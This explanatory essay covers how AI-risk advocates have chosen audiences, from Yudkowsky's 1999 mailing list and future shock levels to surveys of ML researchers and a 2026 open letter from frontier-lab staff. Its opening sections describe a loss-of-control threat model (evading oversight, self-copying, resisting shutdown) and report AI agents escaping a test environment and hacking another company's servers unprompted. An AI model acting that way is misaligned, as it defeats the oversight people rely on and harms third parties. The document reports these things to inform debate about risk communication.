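# Choosing target audiences for public messaging about advanced AI risk

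## The possible audiences and what advocates want from them

Since the late 1990s, people who expect machines to overtake human intelligence have tried to persuade others of their views. Some wanted to bring this about sooner, others wanted to slow or stop it, and a few of the earliest moved from the first group to the second. Both groups had to choose a target audience, the people they would write for, based on what those people could do if persuaded. For example, a programmer who comes to believe that AI is important can build it or refuse to, while a voter, who can do neither, can help vote out a government.

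### Advanced AI and the danger attributed to it

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Its forerunners are the general-purpose systems now in wide use, such as ChatGPT and Claude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Around 2000, writers used the term "the Singularity" for the upheaval they expected from smarter-than-human intelligence. More recent writers tend to use "superintelligence", meaning an AI far beyond human ability.

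Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad ways such a system might kill everyone. People could use it as a weapon, for instance to make a biological agent, or they could lose control of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. The definition covers both people passively handing over control and AI systems actively undermining it to pursue their own goals.

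In the active version of the feared scenario, a company trains a system whose goals differ from the ones people intended. That system helps to build more capable versions of itself faster than people can understand them, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A later version evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. It could then develop weapons or cripple the infrastructure people depend on. The most extreme outcome is extinction, but some people who talk of "doom" mean the collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human control with people still alive.

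Nobody has a scientific method for working out how likely any of this is, and estimates vary widely. Axios collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 10–20% and added that anyone offering such a figure is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

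The direct evidence does not settle whether AI could escape human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for such scenarios, but considers even that a reason to keep monitoring. Bengio's team judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. The following summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's servers without instructions to do so. The incident fell short of a threat to humanity, but public appeals such as 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* now cite it. Campaigners are therefore asking their audiences to act on a danger that experts dispute and nobody has experienced.

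### Promotion and warning in one campaign

Early advocates often promoted AI and warned of catastrophe in the same document. In *The Plan to Singularity*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to create a smarter-than-human AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wanted to move quickly because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he saw a sufficiently powerful AI as the way to prevent that.

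Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. According to MIRI's own history, the founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that there would be a problem of alignment, that is, of making such an AI share humane values. For some years the institute treated building this AI and making it safe as one project. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose stated on its tax form from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

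Outreach that serves one aim can undermine another. Yudkowsky's plan called for programmers and rich donors to be excited about AI and for politicians to leave it alone. But an essay vivid enough to recruit a programmer may also frighten a legislator, and he knew he could not control who read or quoted his work. Conversely, a warning that AI will soon outthink humanity could persuade an ambitious reader to build it first.

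The tension extended beyond the early enthusiasts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building advanced AI systems.

### What each audience could supply

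Potential builders and donors came first, because a project with no staff or money needs both before anything else. In *NOW*, Yudkowsky asked for a few million dollars to set up a foundation that would hire him and perhaps a few others, send someone to ask the "Silicon Tycoons" for more funding, and recruit programmers in numbers comparable to the Manhattan Project. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a mailing list open to people with time, brains, influence or money. He did not expect much from small donors. He wrote in the plan that even institutions that solicit small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large ones.

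Advocates still want to recruit talented people, though for a different job. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has been telling readers about the existential risks of AI since 2016. Its article *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. In a field that small, a few dozen recruits make a visible difference.

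AI researchers can set professional norms about which experiments are reckless, which problems deserve a career, and which worries a serious person may voice at a conference. Between 2013 and 2018, MIRI ran workshops that brought in researchers from various backgrounds to work on alignment. Others have studied researchers as an audience. *Community Outreach*, an index on the discussion site LessWrong, lists Vael Gates's transcripts of interviews with AI researchers and a study of which safety texts machine-learning researchers find compelling.

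A much smaller group works at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These employees can directly influence what their companies train, how they test it and when they release it. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence, so persuading even one employee could matter a lot. Persuasion may still not be enough. Axios notes that shareholders, investors and competitors press these companies to keep building, and even an employee who accepts every argument for caution works under that pressure.

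Policymakers can make laws, and a bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 shows how far those laws could go. It would ban superintelligent AI outright and halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Officials can also decide, without a vote, which risks their existing agencies monitor. Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, while its American counterpart focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

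Members of the public can vote, and they can press politicians through letters, calls, petitions and protests. Turning concern into such action is called mobilisation. 80,000 Hours judges, without having measured it, that the public's combined effect could be enormous, "probably even larger than that of the AI companies", if people come to treat the issue as a priority. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they do not yet rank the issue among their top priorities. Political scientists call this ranking salience, as distinct from what people think about the issue.

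The gap between opinion and action can be very wide, since agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported in September 2026 on a Politico survey in which 48% of Americans favoured pausing work on more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. Yet Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a "Stop the AI Race" protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March that year, though one protest is a poor gauge of national feeling.

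Opinion also varies within "the public". Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found stark differences between individuals and between countries. People in China and India, for example, are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) therefore makes a narrower proposal, to mobilise "at least some groups of the public". Researchers can find such groups by using survey answers to divide the public into segments that share attitudes.

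Campaigners may, however, prefer groups that are already organised, since a survey segment has no office or membership list. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!. They also include organisations that campaign on AI itself, such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation. A union can reach its members quickly and already has access to legislators.

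### Audience, message and messenger

Debates about outreach tend to conflate three choices: whom to address, what to say to them, and who should say it.

The main claim of an extinction message is that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control. A message about near harms covers things people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children or strain on local power and water. Either message can go to any audience. If a survey finds voters unmoved by an extinction message, campaigners could talk to the same voters about jobs, or have a family doctor deliver the warning instead of an AI researcher. The finding supports either change as well as it supports the conclusion some campaigners would draw, that they should stop talking to voters.

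Climate campaigners have had longer to separate these choices. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a communications practitioner, describes how the British charity Climate Outreach does it. The charity divides the British public into seven segments by core values, then works out what moves each segment and whom it trusts to deliver the message. The practitioner complains that nobody in AI safety seems to train trusted non-experts, such as clinicians and religious leaders, to reach sceptical adults who are not looking for information. A commenter on the post pointed out that the analogy may not fully carry over, since AI safety may need quite different audiences.

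In the 2023 extinction statement, eminent scientists and company heads warned of extinction, but the intended audience is harder to identify. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Yet the statement asked for AI risk to become "a global priority", which is mainly for governments to decide.

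An audience can also become a messenger. Lab staff had long been an audience for warnings before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, Common Dreams reported. Politicians are another kind of messenger. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined the same Washington forum on AI that month, and each can presumably reach voters who would ignore the other.

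The main audiences have shifted from people who could build advanced AI towards people who could restrain it. The periods below are approximate and overlap.

| Period | Who mainly spoke | Whom they mainly addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | Yudkowsky; Singularity Institute | Potential builders and donors |
| 2006–2014 | Singularity Institute (from 2013 MIRI); LessWrong | Blog readers; technology enthusiasts; donors |
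| 2015–2022 | MIRI; 80,000 Hours; Gates | AI researchers; people choosing careers |
| 2023–2026 | Center for AI Safety; MIRI; Future of Life Institute; ControlAI; PauseAI; Seismic Foundation; 80,000 Hours | Policymakers; the general public; groups within it |

### Where the positions part

Advocates still disagree about the oldest choice, whether to address a few decision-makers or everybody else. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* leans towards policymakers and experts, partly because a public campaign might split along party lines, but allows that some groups may be better suited to addressing the public. Which side a person takes depends largely on four questions.

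The inevitability claim is the belief that advanced AI will spread whether or not anyone promotes it. Yudkowsky held a version of this belief about the idea of the Singularity: "if we don't spread it, someone else will." Someone who believes the same about the technology itself can recruit builders with a clear conscience, but has little reason to ask voters for a ban.

The choice of audience depends partly on whether a safe outcome can be secured by a small, insulated group, meaning one that makes decisions about AI for everyone with little outside scrutiny or participation. Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to make the ultimate design decisions, which would not be subject to any vote, even a planetary one. Sanders objects to much the same arrangement, complaining in a Common Dreams article that "a handful of the richest people in the world" have made virtually all the decisions. If the engineers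 can be relied on, they are the audience that matters, and public attention is mostly a nuisance to them.

The question of which messages move which audiences is the most testable of the four, though Dreksler and colleagues caution that survey results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

Political scientists disagree about whether public opinion changes policy. *Messages, frames and messengers* cites both Gilens and Page, who find that economic elites dominate policy in the United States, and Burstein, whose review of the research finds that opinion does affect policy, and more so as an issue's salience rises. If Gilens and Page are right, a campaign could persuade most of the country without changing the law.

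## The case for addressing a selected few

If a wealthy or expert minority decides most of what happens, an advocate can save a lot of effort by talking to that minority directly. The people who first promoted advanced AI online had another reason to start small. They expected most listeners to find the idea absurd or frightening, so they looked for the few who could hear it calmly and act on it.

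### The Singularitarian mailing list

Yudkowsky announced his 1999 mailing list to an online group called the Extropians. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* describes them as libertarian techno-optimists and transhumanists, who want technology to carry humans past their biological limits. Prominent members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Some members had been thinking about outreach and resources for years. Yudkowsky (1996) had asked fellow Extropians to help write a form letter outlining their ideas briefly and attractively. A message from den Otter (1998) in *Singularity mailing list* includes a proposal that people start acquiring wealth to set up a superintelligence research facility.

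In the charter for the new list, Yudkowsky wrote that its members shared an interest in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He had heard complaints that the Extropians' own list had too little talk of what to do now, too many poor posts, and no participants with the resources to do anything. He therefore wanted a list that "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers would tolerate even if they were only slightly interested. He vetted every applicant, applying the strictest standards of intelligence, manners and staying on topic to people who had not yet contributed anything and had no resources in demand.

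Members needed time, brains, influence or money, but Yudkowsky said he would not apply the standards evenly, because they were "sensitive to supply and demand". Singularitarians had plenty of brains but not much money, so he expected to relax the dedication requirement enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He hoped the millionaires would pick up some dedication from the poorer enthusiasts and teach them some pragmatism.

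Members had to treat each other's posts as semi-confidential unless the writer marked them as public. Yudkowsky asked them not to quote unmarked posts or even discuss the ideas with friends, which let people suggest a business plan or mention their income. He also set aside a tag, MEME, for messages about popularising the Singularity, such as data on how people react to it or questions about what to put in an interview. One of the first things he planned to post was data on the average Internet user's reactions. Apparently, a small group was meant to work out in private what to tell everyone else.

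Yudkowsky also ruled out some topics, including whether a future is desirable in principle and nearly all philosophy and ethics. People who wanted to argue about those could go back to the Extropians. The rule was sensible for a working group, which gets little done if it keeps reopening its founding assumption, but it made it hard for members to notice if that assumption was wrong.

### Future shock levels

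In the same year Yudkowsky published a scale for judging how strange an idea a listener could take. He called its steps future shock levels, after Alvin Toffler's term for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. A person's level is the most radical technology they can contemplate without being frightened or carried away. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering", meaning the design of ideas that spread. It suggested that readers could quickly identify their own level because lower levels would seem boring and higher ones flaky.

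| Level | What a person at this level takes calmly | Who is typically there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| 1 | Virtual reality; living to a hundred | Programmers, scientists, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality; major genetic engineering; exploring other planets | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology; human-level AI; copying a mind into a computer | Extropians and other transhumanists |
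| 4 | The Singularity; minds far beyond the human; the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

Yudkowsky's rule was that it is hard to introduce anyone to an idea more than one level above their own. An idea one level up tends to produce enthusiasm. Two levels up, the reaction is strong and could be wild excitement or disbelief. Three levels up, it is fear, and he joked that at four the speaker might be burned at the stake. An advocate could therefore discuss medical immortality with someone still nervous about virtual reality, but should not bring up nanotechnology.

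One level 4 idea is that researchers may soon build a machine that improves itself until it is far smarter than any person. A programmer at level 3 already accepts that a machine could match a human, so the advocate only has to explain that a machine able to program as well as its makers could improve itself. After hearing this, the programmer may well ask how to help.

A town councillor at level 0 who hears the same words has to accept human-level AI, self-improvement and the end of human dominance all at once. Under the rule, the advocate should not make the claim to the councillor yet, but could begin with software that does part of an office job and leave the rest for another day. Because this takes time and the programmer is ready now, an advocate with a few hours a week and a project to staff will talk to the programmer.

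The scale could also guide how an advocate words a message. The Foresight Institute thought that careful wording could make level 4 ideas friendlier to newcomers and so move people up the scale. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Memetics*, told advocates to give audiences enough future shock that they feel it, but not so much that they run "screaming into the night". But he had to remind people that the levels described what no longer shocked a person, and he observed in another message that nearly everyone was using them to describe what fascinated people instead.

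The confusion matters because readers can easily mistake a scale of what people can bear for a scale of how much they understand. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* treats the levels as measures of belief and questions why people who learn more should always move up. Suppose a novice gives each of four exotic technologies a 20% chance, while an expert gives one of them 70% and the other three 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average. But if each pictures only the single most likely future, the novice imagines none of the four and the expert imagines one, so the expert seems to expect a more radical future.

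One commenter on the post compared a rising shock level to losing a fear of heights by standing near cliffs every day, which doesn't show that the cliffs are safe. Another said that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are the people already on them. An advocate who relies on the scale can easily mistake someone who understood the idea and rejected it for someone who isn't ready for it.

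Yudkowsky offered no experimental evidence for the one-level rule, and ordinary readers have become more familiar with AI since he wrote it. Someone who uses ChatGPT at work needs much less preparation for a claim about human-level AI than a newspaper reader did in 1999. Even if the rule is right, it is now a weaker reason to keep the audience small.

### Recruiting through the Summits and LessWrong

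From 2006 the Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference where speakers discussed the prospect of smarter-than-human intelligence. In a 2010 LessWrong thread, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a defender of the institute wrote that the event was full of researchers working on general-purpose AI, the group the institute most wanted to impress. Another commenter said that most people at the Summit did not read LessWrong regularly. So the Summit gave the institute a pool of people to draw on beyond LessWrong's readers, and closer to the technology.

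LessWrong, by contrast, was built around Yudkowsky's essays on how people reason badly, which he had begun writing on a blog called *Overcoming Bias*. Most of them could interest a reader who had never thought about AI. One participant in the 2010 thread had first heard of the institute around the end of 2006, from a page that named it as Yudkowsky's employer. The essays persuaded this reader that Yudkowsky "knew how to think", and after that the reader was willing to listen to his strange claims about machines.

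This approach avoids some of the resistance that the shock levels describe, because readers come to trust the writer before they meet the alarming claim. Another commenter suspected that smart people also resist being told about a danger because it implies they failed to work it out themselves, while those who stumble on it feel clever. If so, a website full of essays would recruit smart people better than a lecture would.

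Not everyone who came to read about reasoning became interested in AI. One regular enjoyed the game theory and the quality of the discussion but had no real interest in the Singularity and was thinking of leaving. The grateful reader's story also does not show how many others left after an essay or two, since those people were not around to comment.

### The 2010 argument over public relations

The thread began with *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a complaint that the institute was putting off the people it hoped to attract. It was by a graduate student in pure mathematics who gave his name as Jonah S. in a comment on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He had met many smart people who he wished would take existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, more seriously, but most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible.

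Jonah S. thought the damage spread by association. A listener who finds one claim outlandish trusts the speaker's other claims less. If the speaker is known for worrying about existential risk, that concern loses credibility too. People who have never heard the speaker may then avoid the subject so that they aren't taken for cranks. Jonah S. argued that this happens whether or not the original claim is true.

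Jonah S.'s main example was a remark by Yudkowsky about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said he knew of nobody else who could take over the project. His colleague Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and another colleague would look out for a second Eliezer Yudkowsky. Listeners had no way to check such a claim about his importance, and many would take it as a bid for status. Jonah S. said that donations to the institute did net harm, and he urged donors to withhold money until it required its staff to be more careful.

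Jonah S. reported that Carl Shulman accepted that the institute had done some harm of this kind but thought its overall effect on the cause was positive. Vassar, as Jonah S. understood him, thought that anyone put off by the remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. Jonah S. found this hard to believe, and his position seems stronger, because a mathematician can be quick to dismiss a stranger with grand claims and still be very good at mathematics.

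Other defenders appealed to honesty. One had watched Yudkowsky's online debates expecting him to dodge the awkward questions, admired him for answering them directly, and would have stopped watching if he had waffled. Someone else preferred "a few really good rationalists as allies" to a crowd who thought the idea was cool and did nothing, and cared mainly about the top 5%. Another participant objected that in a democracy the other 95% choose the government.

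A newcomer asked why a layperson's awareness should matter if a "clique of computer and cognitive scientists" has to solve the problem. Someone replied that the awareness of other people could matter too, including officials who fund research, technology companies and investors, political and military decision-makers, and bright young people choosing careers. Most of these are still select groups, though together they are much broader than the clique.

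The most damaging comment came from someone who was unconvinced by the institute's case and thought its image problem came from being cut off from professional science. Epidemiologists have to get past peer reviewers and win government grants, so others have already tested their claims by the time the public hears them. On this view, a more tactful and polished spokesman would not have fixed the underlying problem. The institute needed critics among working AI researchers, and it could find them without addressing the public.

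Both sides argued from their own reactions and those of people they knew, and neither could count the people repelled or recruited. Jonah S. later admitted in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that his posts had damaged his credibility with some of the people he wanted to influence. In 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative. He still considered the concerns legitimate, but less important than he had thought, and no longer applicable to MIRI.

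Fear of ridicule is a good reason to leave out claims that a given audience cannot check, but choosing a small audience may not prevent the ridicule. Yudkowsky may have been speaking to sympathisers when he made the meteorite remark, but the mathematicians still heard about it.

### Keeping the idea intact

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, developed a more careful argument for limited outreach. Kerry Vaughan set it out in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement. Fidelity means how much of an idea's detail survives as it passes from person to person. It is low in the children's game of telephone, where a message gets distorted as players whisper it along a line, but would be high if they forwarded an email instead.

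Vaughan's example is "earning to give", the suggestion that some people should take a well-paid job so they can donate more. Whether this makes sense for a particular person depends on who would otherwise take the job, what else the person is good at, and what skills the job would teach them. Early promoters wrote a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis about it. They also gave interviews, and the press ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

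In this model, a channel's fidelity depends on how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can cover them, whether the listener can respond, and whether the setting lets people change their minds. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation or a multi-day conference does well. Vaughan grants that the headlines probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than the philosophy paper, and that simplifying is sometimes worth it.

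The case against mass media also depends on bad first impressions lasting. To argue that they do, Vaughan uses Owen Cotton-Barratt's model, which separates awareness (how much people know about an idea) from inclination (how favourably they feel towards it). Publicity that raises awareness without improving inclination may win some supporters now but reduce the number who could ever be won over. Vaughan calls this plausible under certain assumptions but offers no measurements. In *Effective outreach*, rsturrock (2021) proposed an experiment that would randomly assign people to see strong, weak or unrelated arguments, then measure how receptive they are to effective altruism. If the weak arguments left people less receptive than the unrelated ones did, Vaughan's worry would have some support.

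In *Models of Community Building*, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it would concentrate on informing people who were already sympathetic, because inclination seemed harder to change than awareness. It also treated a person's impact as the product of their resources, dedication and "realization", and concluded that some people may have many orders of magnitude more impact than others. By this model, a donor with a thousand times the usual resources and a tenth of the usual dedication would have as much impact as a hundred ordinary supporters, other things being equal. Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way about millionaires in 1999.

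The fidelity model fits some messages about AI better than others. A headline can say that advanced AI could kill everyone, but it is too short for an argument about which training methods would make an AI deceive its makers. Even the simpler message would reach the public without the reasoning behind it. That matters if people need the reasoning to judge a proposed law, but much less if they only need to know that many experts are worried.

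High fidelity also doesn't make an idea true. Yudkowsky's list was designed for high fidelity, with vetted readers, careful writing and room for questions, but its purpose was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. By 2003 he had come to see alignment as a serious problem. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is by someone who read the movement's old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, and thought worse of Yudkowsky's track record afterwards. Starting small still has an advantage, because an advocate who changes his mind has far fewer people to correct if he told a few hundred rather than a few million.

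### Scarce talent and the people left out

The Singularity Institute may have had little use for a larger audience in its early years. Its representative told GiveWell (2011) that the institute was still laying the groundwork for a project to build its Friendly AI, and that the project could cost several million dollars a year once it had the right groundwork and team. Many small donations from a larger audience would not have supplied that team.

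Some went further and argued that attracting a large group would do harm. *Should rationality be a movement?* describes the view that solving alignment will take a new discipline of correct reasoning, and that the social pressures of a growing community make its members reason worse. If so, even a successful recruitment drive could set back work on alignment. The claim is hard to test because the people who complain that newcomers have lowered the standard of reasoning are usually the ones who set that standard.

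The shortage of talent can equally justify addressing a wider audience. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* cites a survey in which 716 people identified as effective altruists without qualification and 1,908 said they "sort of" did. Such surveys give only a lower bound on the size of the community, but any plausible total is tiny compared with the number of capable engineers, lawyers and officials in the world. Sophia, in *Sophia's Shortform*, suggests that recruiters also misjudge what exceptional people are like. Many of them may need the same gentle introduction as anyone else. If so, an organisation that writes for ordinary readers would find more of them than one that advertises for exceptional people.

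The selection also depended on things other than ability. A commenter on the history of the Extropians was the right age to have joined them, but lacked good enough English and had no regular internet access until 2004. Yudkowsky's charter asked applicants to name, if they could, known Singularitarians or Extropians who would vouch for them, which favoured people who already had friends in the circle. People who doubted that anyone should build such a machine could not say so on the list.

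Leaving the public out can also give insiders a false picture of what the public thinks. In 2023, the day after *Time* published his call for a moratorium on further AI training runs, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had assumed the idea had no popular support. His friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were more open to it than he thought. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly," he said.

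## The case for persuading researchers, companies and governments

Yudkowsky's mailing list was for people who already wanted to hear about the Singularity. Other advocates also keep their audience small, but they choose people for their jobs, whatever those people currently believe. A few hundred people at the leading companies make most of the decisions that shape the most capable models, and a few hundred legislators could pass a law to constrain them. Voters can influence AI only through such people, so persuading one such person could be worth more than persuading thousands of voters.

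Targeting researchers, companies and governments only works if advocates can change the minds of the people involved and those people are then free to act. Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from AI researchers. Evidence from frontier lab staff and legislators is more useful for judging how much a persuaded person can do.

### AI researchers

In February and March 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. Gates asked each about two arguments. One was that a highly intelligent system will not pursue exactly what its designers intended, which makes it dangerous. The other was that such a system will have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

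The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch it in testing. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, though most of them first wanted to learn more or have a specific research question, while others saw alignment as somebody else's job.

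Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are high figures for one conversation, but the researchers were reporting on themselves to the team that had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group. Some of those who reported a lasting effect may also have become more sceptical.

Interviews take a lot of time, so advocates also wanted to know what they could give researchers to read. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) tested eight introductory essays and talks on about 28 machine-learning (ML) researchers, drawn at random from authors at three conferences. Each researcher received all eight in a set order and rated them from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they were.

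The researchers' favourite was "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Their next choices were Gates's talk about the interviews and an essay in which Sam Bowman urges his colleagues in language processing to engage with safety. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although both are popular with effective altruists. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers.

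Gates and Burns concluded that texts by ML researchers for ML researchers could be particularly useful, but their sample was too small to show which of the top few texts researchers liked most. Steinhardt's text averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap this large would appear about 29% of the time even if researchers liked the two equally. The participants could also see who wrote each text, so they may have been rating the writers' standing in the field.

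A more serious problem is that nobody asked the participants whether a text had changed their minds. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI could bring catastrophe. The researchers may have disliked that conclusion however it was written. If so, an advocate who switches to the better-liked texts will be better received because those texts leave out the main point.

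In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) did test whether reading changed experts' minds. He surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including an essay by the AI scientist Stuart Russell that Gates and Burns had also used. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

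Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field did not find a significant effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. Most of the experts (77%) already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

Field suspects that much of the remaining scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

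These figures do not show that teaching the concepts would make researchers more worried, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field's sample also included some professional safety researchers, who are both worried and well read. Gates's interviews are a better reason for optimism, and they fit the fidelity model's emphasis on long conversations, but an advocate can hold only a limited number of these.

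### What lab staff already know

Researchers at frontier labs seem to need less introduction to the subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All those at frontier companies reported regular internal discussions about AI improving itself. One said that leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. By contrast, a PhD student said that anyone who brought up the subject in a university risked being taken for "a bit of a crackpot".

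Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the topic. Some participants also said people who believe most strongly in fast progress tend to leave academia for the labs. Even so, lab staff have probably heard most of what an advocate would tell them.

A common argument against spending much effort on lab staff is that they already know the case for caution, but commercial and competitive pressure stops them from acting on it, and more information does nothing to relieve that pressure. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to a rival, which then builds the dangerous model anyway. One interviewee, a startup founder, said that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue. By this argument, lab staff would rate high on scale as an audience, but low on neglect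 and tractability.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the hack by its escaped agents. A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that nobody yet has the tools to deliberately set the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

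The signatories asked for the ability to slow or stop AI development if needed, according to The Decoder, but did not ask for a pause. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI suggested starting with more openness about what companies are training and how they use new models internally, then building ways for countries to verify each other's promises.

There were 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved the same day (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so nearly a quarter signed anonymously. By the next day the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

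The signatories were still a small share of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The others may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter. A much larger share of senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

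The letter supports the claim about incentives, since its signatories say that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together.

But the letter also suggests that outreach to lab staff is more useful than the argument about incentives implies. Employees who cannot slow down their own company can ask a government to set the pace for every company, which does not put their employer at a disadvantage. The letter also lets employees see how many of their colleagues agree. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the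 possible need for coordination. Such a letter may therefore work even if its signers learn nothing new about the risk.

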